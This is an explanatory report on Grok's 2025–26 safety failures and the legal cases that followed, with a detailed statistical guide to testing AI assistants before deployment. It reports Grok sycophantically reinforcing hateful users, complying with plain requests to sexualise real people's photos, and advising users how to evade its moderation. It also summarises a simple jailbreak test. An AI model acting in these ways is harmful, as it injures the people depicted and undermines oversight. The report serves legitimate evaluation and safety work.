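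xAI also wrote in August that it had assessed its models in real-world settings and found no high levels of concerning propensities, such as deception or sycophancy. Six weeks earlier, in its own explanation, the bot had reinforced users' hateful leanings in order to keep them engaged. That is at least close to sycophancy. Perhaps the company did not count it because it blamed the instructions, but people on X had met the whole system, instructions included.

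A small test would have revealed the weakness behind the image failure. Testers could have posted photographs of adults who had agreed to take part, then replied to them asking @grok, in plain words, for revealing versions. Even if Grok complied with only one request in ten, the chance that it would comply with none of 50 independent requests would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. AI Forensics reports that users did not have to get around any safeguard, so the true compliance rate was probably much higher.

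Such a test will miss any harm that its grading rules leave out, however the requests are sampled. Until 14 January, an image that put a stranger in a bikini might not have broken any rule that the company applied to Grok. A tester using those rules could have run the 50 requests, seen Grok comply with all of them and recorded a misbehaviour rate of zero.

### The argument that simple tests were enough

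Ordinary tests of the model had already shown that Grok's safeguards were weak, so one could argue that none of this called for representative design. On 10 and 11 July 2025, just after the release of Grok 4, an independent tester asked it for help with topics including chemical weapons, illegal drugs, terrorist propaganda and suicide. The tester avoided elaborate jailbreaks. In the most complex prompts, the tester told Grok to ignore extraneous instructions and said that the purpose was educational. Grok supplied detailed answers, often after writing in its reasoning that the request was dangerous.

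Within days, the company added filters that blocked some requests containing certain keywords, but the tester reported that the filters stopped none of the methods already described. These results gave good reason to expect trouble when the same company gave Grok an image editor and a public audience. On this view, the sensible response was to delay the release, and the company did not need a more precise forecast to do so.

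The objection is stronger for the image failure than for the July one. The tests came two days after the bot went offline, so they could not have warned anyone about the July failure. Only Kim's disputed account describes a relevant warning before it. His complaint is also relevant to images, because he says he told the company in December 2024, after the release of Grok's image generator, that it was giving safety too few resources.

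By the winter, however, xAI's published results had improved. The model card for Grok 4.1, from later in 2025, reported that the model answered only 5% or 7% of harmful requests. A reader who followed model-only tests might have concluded that xAI had largely fixed the weakness, shortly before the worst misuse of Grok on record. What happened in July would have been a better guide, but the newer figures gave readers no reason to think so.

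Text tests also measure a different ability from image tests. Developers train and filter text and images separately, so a model may explain how to make a poison but refuse to undress a stranger in a photo, or the reverse. The independent tester had not tried image editing and had deliberately left out child safety. The report consisted of striking examples, which show that Grok could fail in those ways but not how often.

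Even a complete set of text tests would not have shown how many victims there would be. A sexualised picture in a public thread can hurt the person in it as soon as it appears, whereas a great deal still has to happen after a model gives someone instructions for a weapon before anyone is hurt. The number of these pictures depended on a free button, a platform full of photographs and a post by the platform's owner. The same model behind a paid API, with the same weak safeguards, would have produced far fewer and published none.

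The objection is right about the decision to release. If a company intends to hold back any assistant that edits images to undress strangers on request, it needs only the 50 plain requests, which it could send in an empty thread. It needs to know about the traffic if it wants to argue that the failures will be rare enough to accept, or to decide how many moderators to hire.

### The European inquiry

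The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services, and to do so before they introduce functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks. In January 2026 the European Commission opened a formal investigation into X. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act* says the investigation covers, among other things, whether X assessed the risks of Grok's functions and sent the assessment to the Commission before deploying them. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* notes that opening the case did not prejudge its outcome.

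Vergnolle examined X's three public annual risk reports and found that none of them assessed Grok. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk because it considered its controls adequate. AI Forensics notes that X named generative AI as a significant source of risk but didn't mention Grok. X may have given the Commission a separate assessment that outsiders haven't seen.

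Part of the dispute is about what counts as the system. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X had to include it in its risk assessment. When AI Forensics wrote its brief in January, the Act did not cover Grok's own website and app. An assessment limited to X would have left out the more explicit images, while testing only the model would have left out the public threads.

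The Commission had not reached a decision when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after the case opened. An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people in pictures took effect that week. Vergnolle questions whether a new ban will achieve more than properly enforcing the duty X already had.

### The suits by Virginia and Oregon

On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon became the first American states to sue over the images, according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok AI's Creation of Child Sexual Abuse Images* (2026). Both states rely on consumer protection law and accuse SpaceX and its subsidiaries of misleading people about Grok's safeguards. Virginia calls the weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature", which, if true, would mean the company knew about them without needing a test.

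Oregon's complaint deals more directly with testing, alleging that Grok lacked adequate red-teaming before release, filtering of requests and images, independent evaluation, and monitoring of how users got around its restrictions. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) reports these allegations and gives the company's reply at length.

The company said that sexual content involving minors is abhorrent, and that the people who tried to make it had deliberately broken the rules and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It said it had promptly tightened its protections earlier in the year, and that classifiers now screen every request before Grok makes an image and every image afterwards.

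The kind of test that would have found the problem depends on whether users had to get around safeguards. If only determined attackers could get such images, the company needed better red-teaming, and a sample of ordinary requests might not have produced any. If plain requests were enough, as AI Forensics says, almost any test that included the feature would have exposed the problem.

The two sides may partly be describing different images. The company's reply concerns explicit images and sexual content involving minors, while the published counts include many images of adults in swimwear. Users may well have needed tricks to get some of the most explicit material, but Bouchaud documented a case in which Grok fulfilled a plainly worded, explicit request about a teenager. Reuters found in February that Grok still made sexualised images after the new restrictions, even when users warned it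 that the people shown had not consented.

Virginia's investigators later ran their own tests. According to Claims Journal, they found the moderation inconsistent, and Grok advised users to avoid the words that triggered it. A test that only counts refusals would miss this second fault, because it would record a refusal even though the accompanying advice would help the user succeed on the next attempt.

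Oregon also cites reports of suspected child exploitation that xAI and X sent to the American clearing house for such cases. These reports rose from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026. The increase fits the state's argument, but it is a poor measure of Grok's failures because the reports cover suspected exploitation of every kind, and a company that starts looking harder will also report more.

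Neither state's allegations had been resolved by 2 December, when *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reviewed the cases. If the cases proceed, the courts could order xAI to hand over its records of what it tested before opening the image tools to everyone. Until then, outsiders can compare the failure only with the tests xAI chose to publish.

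## How many situations to test and how to weight them

Even if xAI had published every test it ran before opening its image tools, readers could not have calculated the number of failures on X directly from the scores, because the mix of situations on X differs from the mix in the tests.

### Reweighting a test score

A tester who knows the failure rate for each type of situation can correct for the mixture:

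**platform's misbehaviour rate = sum, over all types of situation, of (share of traffic × misbehaviour rate for that type)**

Suppose an assistant fails in 2% of hostile threads and 0.01% of ordinary ones (both figures are invented). A red team builds a test set in which 90% of the threads are hostile. Its score is

**0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 0.01% ≈ 1.8%**

If only 1% of threads on the platform are hostile, the live failure rate is about 0.03%, a sixtieth of the 1.8% test score. At @grok's rate of 13,000 replies an hour, the account would post about 4.4 million replies every two weeks, and about 1,300 of them would be failures. Using the test score as a forecast would give 79,000. If an election then raised the hostile share to 5%, failures would rise to about 4,800 every two weeks.

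The weighted sum corrects only the proportions between types of situation. If the red team wrote the nastiest threads it could think of, the 2% failure rate is too high for the hostile threads that people actually start, and changing the weight of the whole type can't fix that.

### When a test finds no failures

Many tests of rare failures end without finding any. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound, and it is roughly

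**upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n**

The rule uses 3 because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to fellow surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths. They credit it to the statistician James Hanley and apply it to samples of more than 30.

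After ten thousand trials without a failure, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 0.03%, or about 94 failures a day at @grok's volume. The tester needs 300,000 such trials to lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, and even that rate would mean about three failures a day.

The bound is the highest plausible rate, so it makes a poor estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds to be cautious can lead to errors in further calculations. Suppose 3,000 replies contain no failures in any of 30 categories. The bound for each category is 0.1%, and the bound for all the categories together is also 0.1%, because none of the 3,000 replies failed in any way. Adding up the 30 separate bounds would wrongly give 3%.

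The 3/n rule covers only failures that the grader looks for. For kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet, there is a classic estimate by Alan Turing and I. J. Good:

**chance that the next trial shows a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of trials**

If six kinds of failure each appeared exactly once in a test of 3,000 conversations, the chance that the next conversation shows a new kind of failure is about 0.2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes an upper bound on this chance that stays valid no matter when the tester stops. The paper checks the bound with 1,000 simulated evaluations, each making 3,000 draws from a collection of 4,961 coding sessions, where the true chance is known. Using the bound on a platform still requires somebody to recognise a new kind of failure the first time it appears.

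### Testing risky situations more often

A random sample of 10,000 requests from the invented platform would include about 100 hostile threads. The tester could expect three failures, two of them in hostile threads, and an estimate based on three failures is very imprecise.

In stratified sampling, the tester decides how many tests to run for each type of situation and then applies the reweighting formula. For a fixed total, the most precise estimate comes from making the number of tests for each type proportional to

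**share of traffic × √(p × (1 − p))**

where p is the failure rate for that type. The tester can get a rough value of p from a small pilot. In the example, the best split puts about 12% of the tests in hostile threads. The table shows how many tests different splits need to match the precision of 10,000 random requests.

| Share of tests in hostile threads | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1% (as on the platform) | 10,000 |
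| 12% | 4,300 |
| 50% | 6,700 |
| 90% | 33,000 |

Some oversampling of hostile threads cuts the number of tests needed for a given precision by more than half, but using 90% of the tests on them, as the red team does, more than triples it, even if the results are weighted correctly. This is because ordinary threads produce a third of all failures in this example, and the red team has hardly tested them. If the model failed only once in a million replies in ordinary threads, nearly all failures would come from hostile threads, and the best split of tests between the two would reduce the number needed by a factor of about 35.

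Importance sampling extends this idea by giving every situation its own chance of selection. Each failure then counts in proportion to

**weight = chance of the situation on the platform ÷ chance of the situation in the test**

If a thread was 12 times as likely to come up in the test as on the platform, a failure in it counts as a twelfth of a failure. The resulting estimate of the assistant's failure rate on the platform is right on average as long as every situation in which the assistant can fail has some chance of selection.

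Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, tested three small language models on school mathematics problems, making about 100,000 versions of each problem by changing the names and numbers. On a problem about golf balls, one model's errors were highly concentrated, with 82% occurring when a particular fraction was 2/7. A program learned which versions caused errors and drew more of them, and in the best case it needed 156 times fewer trials than uniform sampling. On another problem, the same model's errors were more frequent and more spread out, and the method saved almost no trials.

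The 156-fold saving would be a poor guide for a platform. It applies to the majority vote of 16 answers to each question, which filters out random errors and leaves systematic ones. With a vote of four answers, the saving on the same problem was only about 6%, and users of @grok get a single reply. Kim and colleagues also made every version equally likely, whereas a tester on X has to estimate how often each version occurs.

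*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method that Pinterest uses on its live platform. Each day the company samples posts according to their views and a risk score from its existing safety models, then reweights the results. In three policy areas, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone.

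Dobi and colleagues also used a simulation to find out when oversampling backfires. Including the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. When they raised the score to the fourth power, violations filled a fifth of the sample, but the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. The few low-scoring posts that still got into the sample carried enormous weights, so the estimate depended mainly on them. The statistician Leslie Kish's formula measures this loss:

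**effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights**

If 99 replies have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the hundred replies are worth about four.

Oversampling is therefore most misleading when the risk score misses a new kind of failure. A model trained on last year's abuse might give a low score to a plain request to change someone's clothes in a photograph. Few such requests would enter the test, and most tests would find no failures among them. Occasionally a test would include a failure, and its large weight would make the estimate far too high. The estimates are still right on average, but a company that runs the test once could get one that is badly wrong. Kim and colleagues reduced this risk by drawing 10% to 50% of their trials from the original distribution.

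### Twenty versions of one thread

All of these calculations assume that the trials are independent. But testers often write one thread and then have a language model produce 20 variants of it. If the assistant handles the original badly, it will probably handle most of the variants badly too. The design effect measures how much information this costs:

**design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ**

Here m is the number of variants of each thread. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the proportion of the variation in results that comes from differences between threads rather than among variants of the same thread. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent trials. Each variant counts as an independent trial when ρ is 0, but twenty variants of a thread count as only one when ρ is 1.

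Responses to the same prompt are often correlated enough to matter. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individuals, collected 2,400 responses, an average of 20 per prompt. The correlation was 0.258, which gives a design effect of 5.90, so the responses provided only as much information as 407 independent ones. The margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect (*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, 2026), so it was about 2.4 times as wide as it would have been with 2,400 independent responses.

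*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on maintaining industrial machines, has about 45 variants of each underlying rule, and results on variants of the same rule have a correlation of about 0.9. Its thousands of questions therefore provide about as much information as 130 independent ones. Accounting for this raises the margin of error on a score of 75% from 1.2 points to 7.5, which is too wide to separate the three leading models, whose scores are within a point of each other. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), accounting for clusters of related questions raised the number of questions needed to separate two models from 432 to 13,621.

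Clustering also weakens the evidence from a test with no failures. Suppose a tester runs 300,000 trials without a failure, using 15,000 threads with 20 variants each, and ρ is again 0.258. The trials are equivalent to about 51,000 independent ones, which raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 17,000. The design effect is only a rough guide when there are no failures. A beta-binomial model, which represents the clustering directly, gives a bound of about 1 in 32,000, still about three times what the tester would have reported by treating the trials as independent.

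Real threads also cluster around events. After a flood, a thousand people may ask @grok about the same photograph. These requests belong in a random sample of that week's traffic, but they are weak evidence of how the assistant will handle next week's photographs. A tester who wants to generalise beyond that week has to count different events as well as requests.

In 1973, Herbert Clark pointed out this problem in psychology experiments with words. Researchers compared types of words using a few examples, then analysed the results as if those examples were the only words of interest. In statistical terms, they treated words as a fixed factor. Clark wanted them to treat words as a random factor, meaning a sample from a larger population, as they already did with people. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) applies his criticism to a mathematics benchmark for language models.

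*Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) found that social psychologists still rarely allowed for the sampling of stimuli, such as photographs of faces, despite repeated warnings. Ignoring this sampling when analyzing data repeats the double standard Brunswik criticized. The paper proposed statistical models that treat both people and stimuli as random factors.

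Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, reviewed 100 brain-imaging experiments and judged that 63 should have treated their stimuli as random. They also simulated experiments in which responses varied moderately between stimuli. The correct analysis, which treats stimuli as random, reduced the standardised effect by 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli. Adding participants made the usual analysis more misleading because it gave a more exact measure of the response to those 16 stimuli without making the stimuli more typical.

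In a test of an assistant, reruns have the same effect as those extra participants. A tester who can do 20,000 runs and only wants to estimate the platform's rate would do best to run 20,000 unrelated threads once each.

Some parts of a test are fixed rather than random in this sense. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats test questions and prompt wordings as random but the model as fixed, because testers usually choose a model on purpose and want to know about that one. Threads can also be fixed, as when xAI reran its repaired bot on the threads that had set off the July failure because it wanted to know about those threads in particular.

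### Weighting by views and severity

So far, every reply has counted the same. Pinterest instead measures what people see:

**exposure-weighted rate = views of violating posts ÷ views of all posts**

This can change which version of an assistant looks safer. Suppose version A is the assistant from before, which fails in 2% of hostile threads and 0.01% of ordinary ones. Version B fails in only 1% of hostile threads but 0.03% of ordinary ones. Hostile threads are 1% of traffic, and replies in them average 1,000 views, compared with 100 elsewhere. (All these figures are invented.)

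| Measure | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad replies per 100,000 replies | 30 | 40 |
| Views of bad replies per 100,000 views | 193 | 119 |
| The same, counting each view in an ordinary thread ten times | 274 | 364 |

Version A has fewer bad replies, but version B's get fewer views. The last row adds a weight for severity. In this example, the failures in hostile threads are mostly swearing, while those in ordinary threads falsely accuse private individuals, and the company considers a view of such an accusation ten times as bad as a view of swearing. With that weight, A is the better version again.

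No statistical method can determine whether ten is the right number, but a company can report failures by type and severity before combining them, so that readers can apply their own weights.

Dobi and colleagues count views after publication, but a tester has to predict them before release. View counts for earlier replies in similar threads are a reasonable starting point, but they will be too low for bad replies if those spread because they are bad. A few very popular threads may also dominate the result, which reduces the effective sample size in the same way as extreme sampling weights. Pinterest's system flags estimates that depend on a few heavily weighted posts.

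### When the grader makes more mistakes than the assistant

In a large test, another language model usually decides which replies are bad. Let r be the share of bad replies that it catches and f the share of good replies that it wrongly flags. Then

**measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)**

Suppose the true rate of bad replies is 0.03%, the grader catches 90% of them, and it wrongly flags one good reply in 1,000. Out of 100,000 replies, 30 are bad and the grader catches 27 of them. It also flags about 100 good ones. The measured rate is 0.127%, more than four times the true rate, although the grader judges 99.9% of replies correctly.

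False flags also make changes in the true rate look smaller. If the true rate doubles to 0.06%, the measured rate rises by only about a fifth, to 0.154%. A frozen grader, such as the one Williams and colleagues used, has the same problem.

A tester who knows r and f can solve the equation for the true rate:

**true rate = (measured rate − f) ÷ (r − f)**

Dobi and colleagues use this correction, named after Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen, when false flags make up a noticeable part of the measured rate. The corrected rate is very sensitive to f. If f is really 0.10% in the example, a tester who believes it is 0.12% gets a corrected rate of 0.008%, while one who believes it is 0.08% gets 0.052%. To estimate f to within 0.02 percentage points, people would have to check nearly 100,000 good replies.

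When failures are rare, having people read everything the grader flags takes much less work. In the example, they would read 127 replies and keep 27. Dividing 27 by the 90% catch rate gives the correct total of 30. The tester still has to estimate the catch rate, but an error in that estimate changes the total less. An estimate of 80% would give about 34.

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) finds that repeated verdicts by one model grader are correlated and applies the design effect to them. Ten such verdicts may carry only as much information as a few independent ones. Human reviewers also make mistakes, and in Pinterest's tests the majority verdict of three people was closer to the experts' verdict than a single reviewer's was.

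### What a clean red-team result can prove

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, names three conditions that a test must meet before anyone can generalise from it to live use:

- **Statistical sufficiency.** The test has enough trials to distinguish a real difference from chance.
- **Distributional validity.** Its inputs represent those the model will receive after release.
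- **Structural generalisation.** The model avoids the harm itself and has not merely learned to refuse familiar wordings.

Kaur checked eight public test suites against the first condition. If one model fails on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%, the suites have a 15% to 59% chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts for each model, and the largest suite has 2,100.

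Showing that one model's failure rate is below a given limit takes fewer prompts than comparing two models. The table gives Kaur's figures for the chance that a model with the failure rate on the left passes every prompt. The widely used benchmark AdvBench has 520 prompts.

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
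| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% |

Kaur concludes that people who call safety benchmarks worthless are overreacting. A clean result on AdvBench, with no failures in 520 prompts, is good evidence against a failure rate of 1%, because a model with that rate should have failed about five times. It favors a rate of 0.5% over 1% more strongly than exactly one failure would. For rates below about 0.13%, a single failure is stronger evidence than none.

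On the second condition, Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. By one measure of wording, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the real queries. The real queries came mostly from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks. Kaur also points out that a test with no failures sets no limit on the live failure rate unless something links the test situations to the live ones. All the failures could lie in situations that the test left out. Drawing the test situations at random from the platform supplies that link, at least for the period sampled.

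For the third condition, Kaur relies on published attacks in which rewording or translating a request got past a model's refusals. Kaur did not test the eight suites for this.

Kaur's framework also covers red teams that adapt their attacks. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. How strongly a failed attack suggests that a model is safe depends on how much more often the attack fails against safe models than unsafe ones. Suppose an attack breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. If it breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, a failure lowers the odds by only a third. Developers who report only an attack's success rate leave out this comparison, which readers need to interpret the result.

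They often leave out simpler numbers too. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 harmful prompts had produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were worse than the refusal. The rate per response is the one that matters to users, because they see individual responses.

Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is old and that the failure rates are assumptions. Using a single scale for all eight suites is also a simplification, because they measure different things. One tests whether models refuse harmless requests, and another consists of multiple-choice questions.

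Kaur's claim that some failures are too rare for any feasible benchmark depends on a budget of 100,000 independent trials. With that budget, a clean result can't halve the odds that a model is unsafe if the failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Larger budgets are possible. OpenAI's study of its forecasts drew on about 1.3 million conversations, and a million independent trials would lower the limit tenfold. At @grok's volume, though, a rate of 1.4 in 100,000 would mean about four failures a day. A company that can't accept four altered photographs of children a day would need another safeguard, such as disabling edits to photographs of real people.

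## A worked plan for testing an assistant before it posts in public

Plaza is an invented social platform where people post in public threads. Its users can already ask a private text assistant about any post and add captions to other people's pictures. The company now wants an assistant that replies in the thread when somebody tags it and edits photographs there on request. It expects about 100,000 requests a day once everyone has access. All figures about Plaza are invented.

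### Stating the claim

Plaza's managers want to know whether the assistant is safe, but nobody can test that until the managers decide what counts as harm and to whom. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes asking the people who decide on a system, those who will use it and those who stand to lose from it about their concerns. An evaluation team turns these concerns into things it can measure and records them in a "context brief", which also separates what the team can find out before deployment from what it can observe only in use.

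Plaza therefore talks to moderators, frequent posters, parents and groups that support victims of image abuse. One parent is afraid of what strangers might do with her daughter's picture. In response, the team decides to measure how often the system grants a request to sexualise a real person and how long such a picture stays up. It can measure the first before release but the second only afterwards.

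There is little evidence for context specification. Holmes and colleagues illustrate it with a rail operator's hiring software but don't show that it led to a better evaluation. Still, the interviews take only a few weeks, and victims' groups would probably have noticed that xAI's list of benchmarks included nothing about photographs of real people.

Plaza settles on two claims:

- In the first four weeks, fewer than 1 in 10,000 published replies to English-language requests will seriously harm anyone.
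- No plainly worded request will produce a sexualised image of a real person who has not agreed to it.

The first claim is about frequency, so it needs a representative sample. The target population is every English request made in a public thread during those weeks, including requests that users later delete, together with each request's thread, images and search results. To test the second claim, the team has to search for failures directly. If the managers can't say which result would make them postpone the release, the claims are still too vague.

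### Drawing threads from the records

Nobody has tagged the new assistant yet, so Plaza has no log of public requests. The closest match is the requests people send the private assistant about public posts. The team draws 200,000 of these at random from the past four weeks, along with the threads they refer to. Private users have no audience, so they probably ask for support in an argument less often than public users will. The team therefore gives requests for support extra weight, and tries several weights because nobody knows the right one.

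These users thought they were asking in private. Plaza leaves out anyone who has opted out of research, keeps the sample on its own servers and deletes it after the evaluation. It also replaces private individuals' names with invented ones. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends redacting logs and restricting access to them, so that an evaluation doesn't leak private information.

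Privacy protection makes the sample less representative. People who opt out may ask about more sensitive subjects. The team leaves politicians' names in place because replacing them would prevent the model from using information about those politicians. The sample also lacks deleted threads. Plaza's moderators keep removed threads for a limited time, so they draw a separate sample from those and run the test on it themselves.

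The team then compares the sample with statistics that Plaza can compute without reading the threads, such as the share with a photograph. If 30% of all threads have photographs but only 20% of the sampled threads do, some step is discarding threads with photographs.

### Situations for a feature with no history

The image editor is new, so Plaza instead uses records from the captioning tool, which show whose photographs strangers choose and which captions moderators remove. The team turns these records into 20,000 edit requests, each with a different photograph.

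Plaza can also use research on X. Migliarini and colleagues found that Grok copied hostile users' tone, but they saw no case in which it complied with a direct request for something like bomb-making instructions. This is a reason to devote more of the text tests to hostile threads than to bomb-making, but it offers little guidance for tests with photographs.

Plaza pays victims, moderators and investigators to describe abuse that the records don't contain. They might report a pattern seen on X, where a teenager asks for a harmless costume and a stranger then asks for something degrading. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (Truong, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn a few experts' knowledge into many test cases. The experts fill in a form that covers who will use the system, what the test should measure, what every case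 must contain and what should vary. A language model then writes the cases.

Truong and colleagues tried this with social workers in American schools who use chatbots. Five of the six who compared the results preferred cases written from the form to cases written from a short description and a few examples. The form also improved coverage of the possible combinations of people, observations and interpretations, but only from 0.16 to 0.23, where 1 is complete. These results are encouraging, but the study was small, with nine experts from one organisation and sets of 100 cases.

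In its results, giving the model example prompts slightly reduced coverage, perhaps because the model stayed close to them, and a good description of the users made the content more realistic. Plaza's team should therefore use the interviews to ask victims who does this and how the approach varies. The team doesn't need to collect many detailed accounts of victims' worst experiences.

Experts can still miss risks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for known risks their designers defined beforehand. Only 34% stated which risks they covered. Plaza therefore gives a few testers a closed copy of the platform and time to try whatever they like, and it publishes a list of what nobody tested. If moderators read a batch of the cases and recognise none from their work, the team has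 to go back to the experts.

To test requests for sexualised edits, Plaza uses only photographs of paid adults who have agreed to have their pictures used this way. To test requests about children, the team disconnects the image generator and checks only whether the request would have reached it.

Suppose the system refuses all 3,000 plain requests for sexualised edits. If the attempts are independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.1%. At that rate, with 500 attempts a day on the platform, one might succeed every two days. The test therefore can't prove the second claim, that "no plainly worded request" will succeed, so Plaza also needs a check on finished images.

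### Running everything except publication

The team runs the complete deployed system, including the search tool, the filters and the code that assembles the input, and disables only the command that publishes the reply. Testing the model alone would miss faults like the one behind Grok's July 2025 failure. The team saves each thread as it was when the user asked, along with the web pages that search could have found that day. It runs every thread once, then reruns only the failures to see which ones happen every time.

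To check the setup, the team also runs the existing private assistant in it and compares its failure rate there with its failure rate in real use. If the two rates differ greatly, the team has to fix the setup before it tests the new assistant.

Frozen threads contain no news from today. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) describes shadow deployment, in which a new version receives the same live input as the current one but controls nothing. The paper's case study concerns robots and other embodied agents, but the idea suits Plaza. Whenever someone asks the private assistant about a post, the new version also writes a reply, which only the testers see. The testers then examine the cases where the two versions' replies differ.

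### Simulated users who answer back

In all these tests, nobody reacts to the assistant's reply. On a real platform, people would argue with it, copy the edited picture into another thread or ask for a more extreme version. Plaza uses language models to play these people, so the team needs to know how far it can trust the models' reactions.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. The AI agent serving them succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but it succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, in up to 77.8% of tasks. The simulators made the agent's work easier by giving information early and staying polite. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's. Instructions based on these findings made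 one simulator more humanlike in some ways but less humanlike overall.

Simulated threads have similar faults. *ThreadBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated discussions with real Reddit threads on 12 measures, such as politeness and the depth of replies. Two existing simulators, OASIS and SynthPAI, matched real threads on 0–17% of the measures, depending on the subject and the model. A new method that plans each discussion from a real thread matched them on 58–100% of the measures with two models but only 17–42% with a third. It was least reliable on politeness, disagreement and the length of comments. Plaza cares most about the first two, because it expects the most trouble in hostile threads.

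Plaza can't rely on people to spot bad simulations. Annotators failed to tell OASIS threads from real ones in 61.1% of pairs, even though 46% of comments in the real threads were replies to other comments and none in the OASIS threads were.

An automated judge may be no better. In *ToolTurns* (2026), one gave simulated users a higher average score (0.851) than a reference set of dialogues (0.772), partly because it rewarded longer conversations. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as the wrong goal or a readiness to accept broken work. Three existing sets of quality measures detected five or six of them. Their new set detected all ten, but they had designed both the measures and the faults.

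Some evidence also favours simulation. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, used OASIS to show real posts from X to 13,835 simulated users. Adding news to their feeds increased their engagement with news, as a similar change had done in a study of real people. So OASIS got the direction of this effect right, even though it had produced unrealistic threads. But the two studies measured different kinds of engagement, and the simulated feeds had no images. Li and colleagues recommend using such simulations to screen ideas before testing them on people.

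Plaza uses simulated users only to find chains of events that lead to harm, not to estimate failure rates. The team then repeats 200 of the simulated conversations with paid adults on the closed copy of the platform. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend a similar check on a subset of tasks. If the assistant fails more often with people than with simulated users, the simulated users were less challenging than real people, and Plaza should disregard any simulated tests that the assistant passed.

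### Rating harm to three parties

Graders rate how much harm each reply does, from 0 (none) to 3 (serious), separately for the person who asked, the person the reply depicts or discusses, and the audience.

| Reply | Person who asked | Person depicted or discussed | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts a stranger in a bikini, as requested | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Calls a genuine flood photograph fake | 1 | 2 | 3 |
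| Recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine | 3 | 0 | 2 |

A reply counts as a serious failure if any of its ratings is 3. Averaging the ratings would give the bikini picture only 1.3, even though it could do lasting damage to the woman in it.

The graders need to know who the assistant is answering. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another model rated the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, once without knowing who had asked and once with a profile of the user. The answers scored about 5 ("safe") without a profile, but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the profile described a highly vulnerable user, such as someone with little money and a chronic illness. For users at low risk, the scores stayed the same or rose slightly.

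Kempermann and colleagues also included as many as five facts about the user in the question. The answers improved a little, but for highly vulnerable users the informed rating was still about a point below the uninformed one. No experts checked the model's ratings, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction was the same for all three models and both subjects. People are likely to reveal even less about themselves when they tag an assistant in public, so Plaza can't count on requests to contain what the grader needs.

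Plaza's graders rate each reply twice, first without background and then with a short profile of each person involved. If the two ratings never differ, the graders are probably ignoring the profiles.

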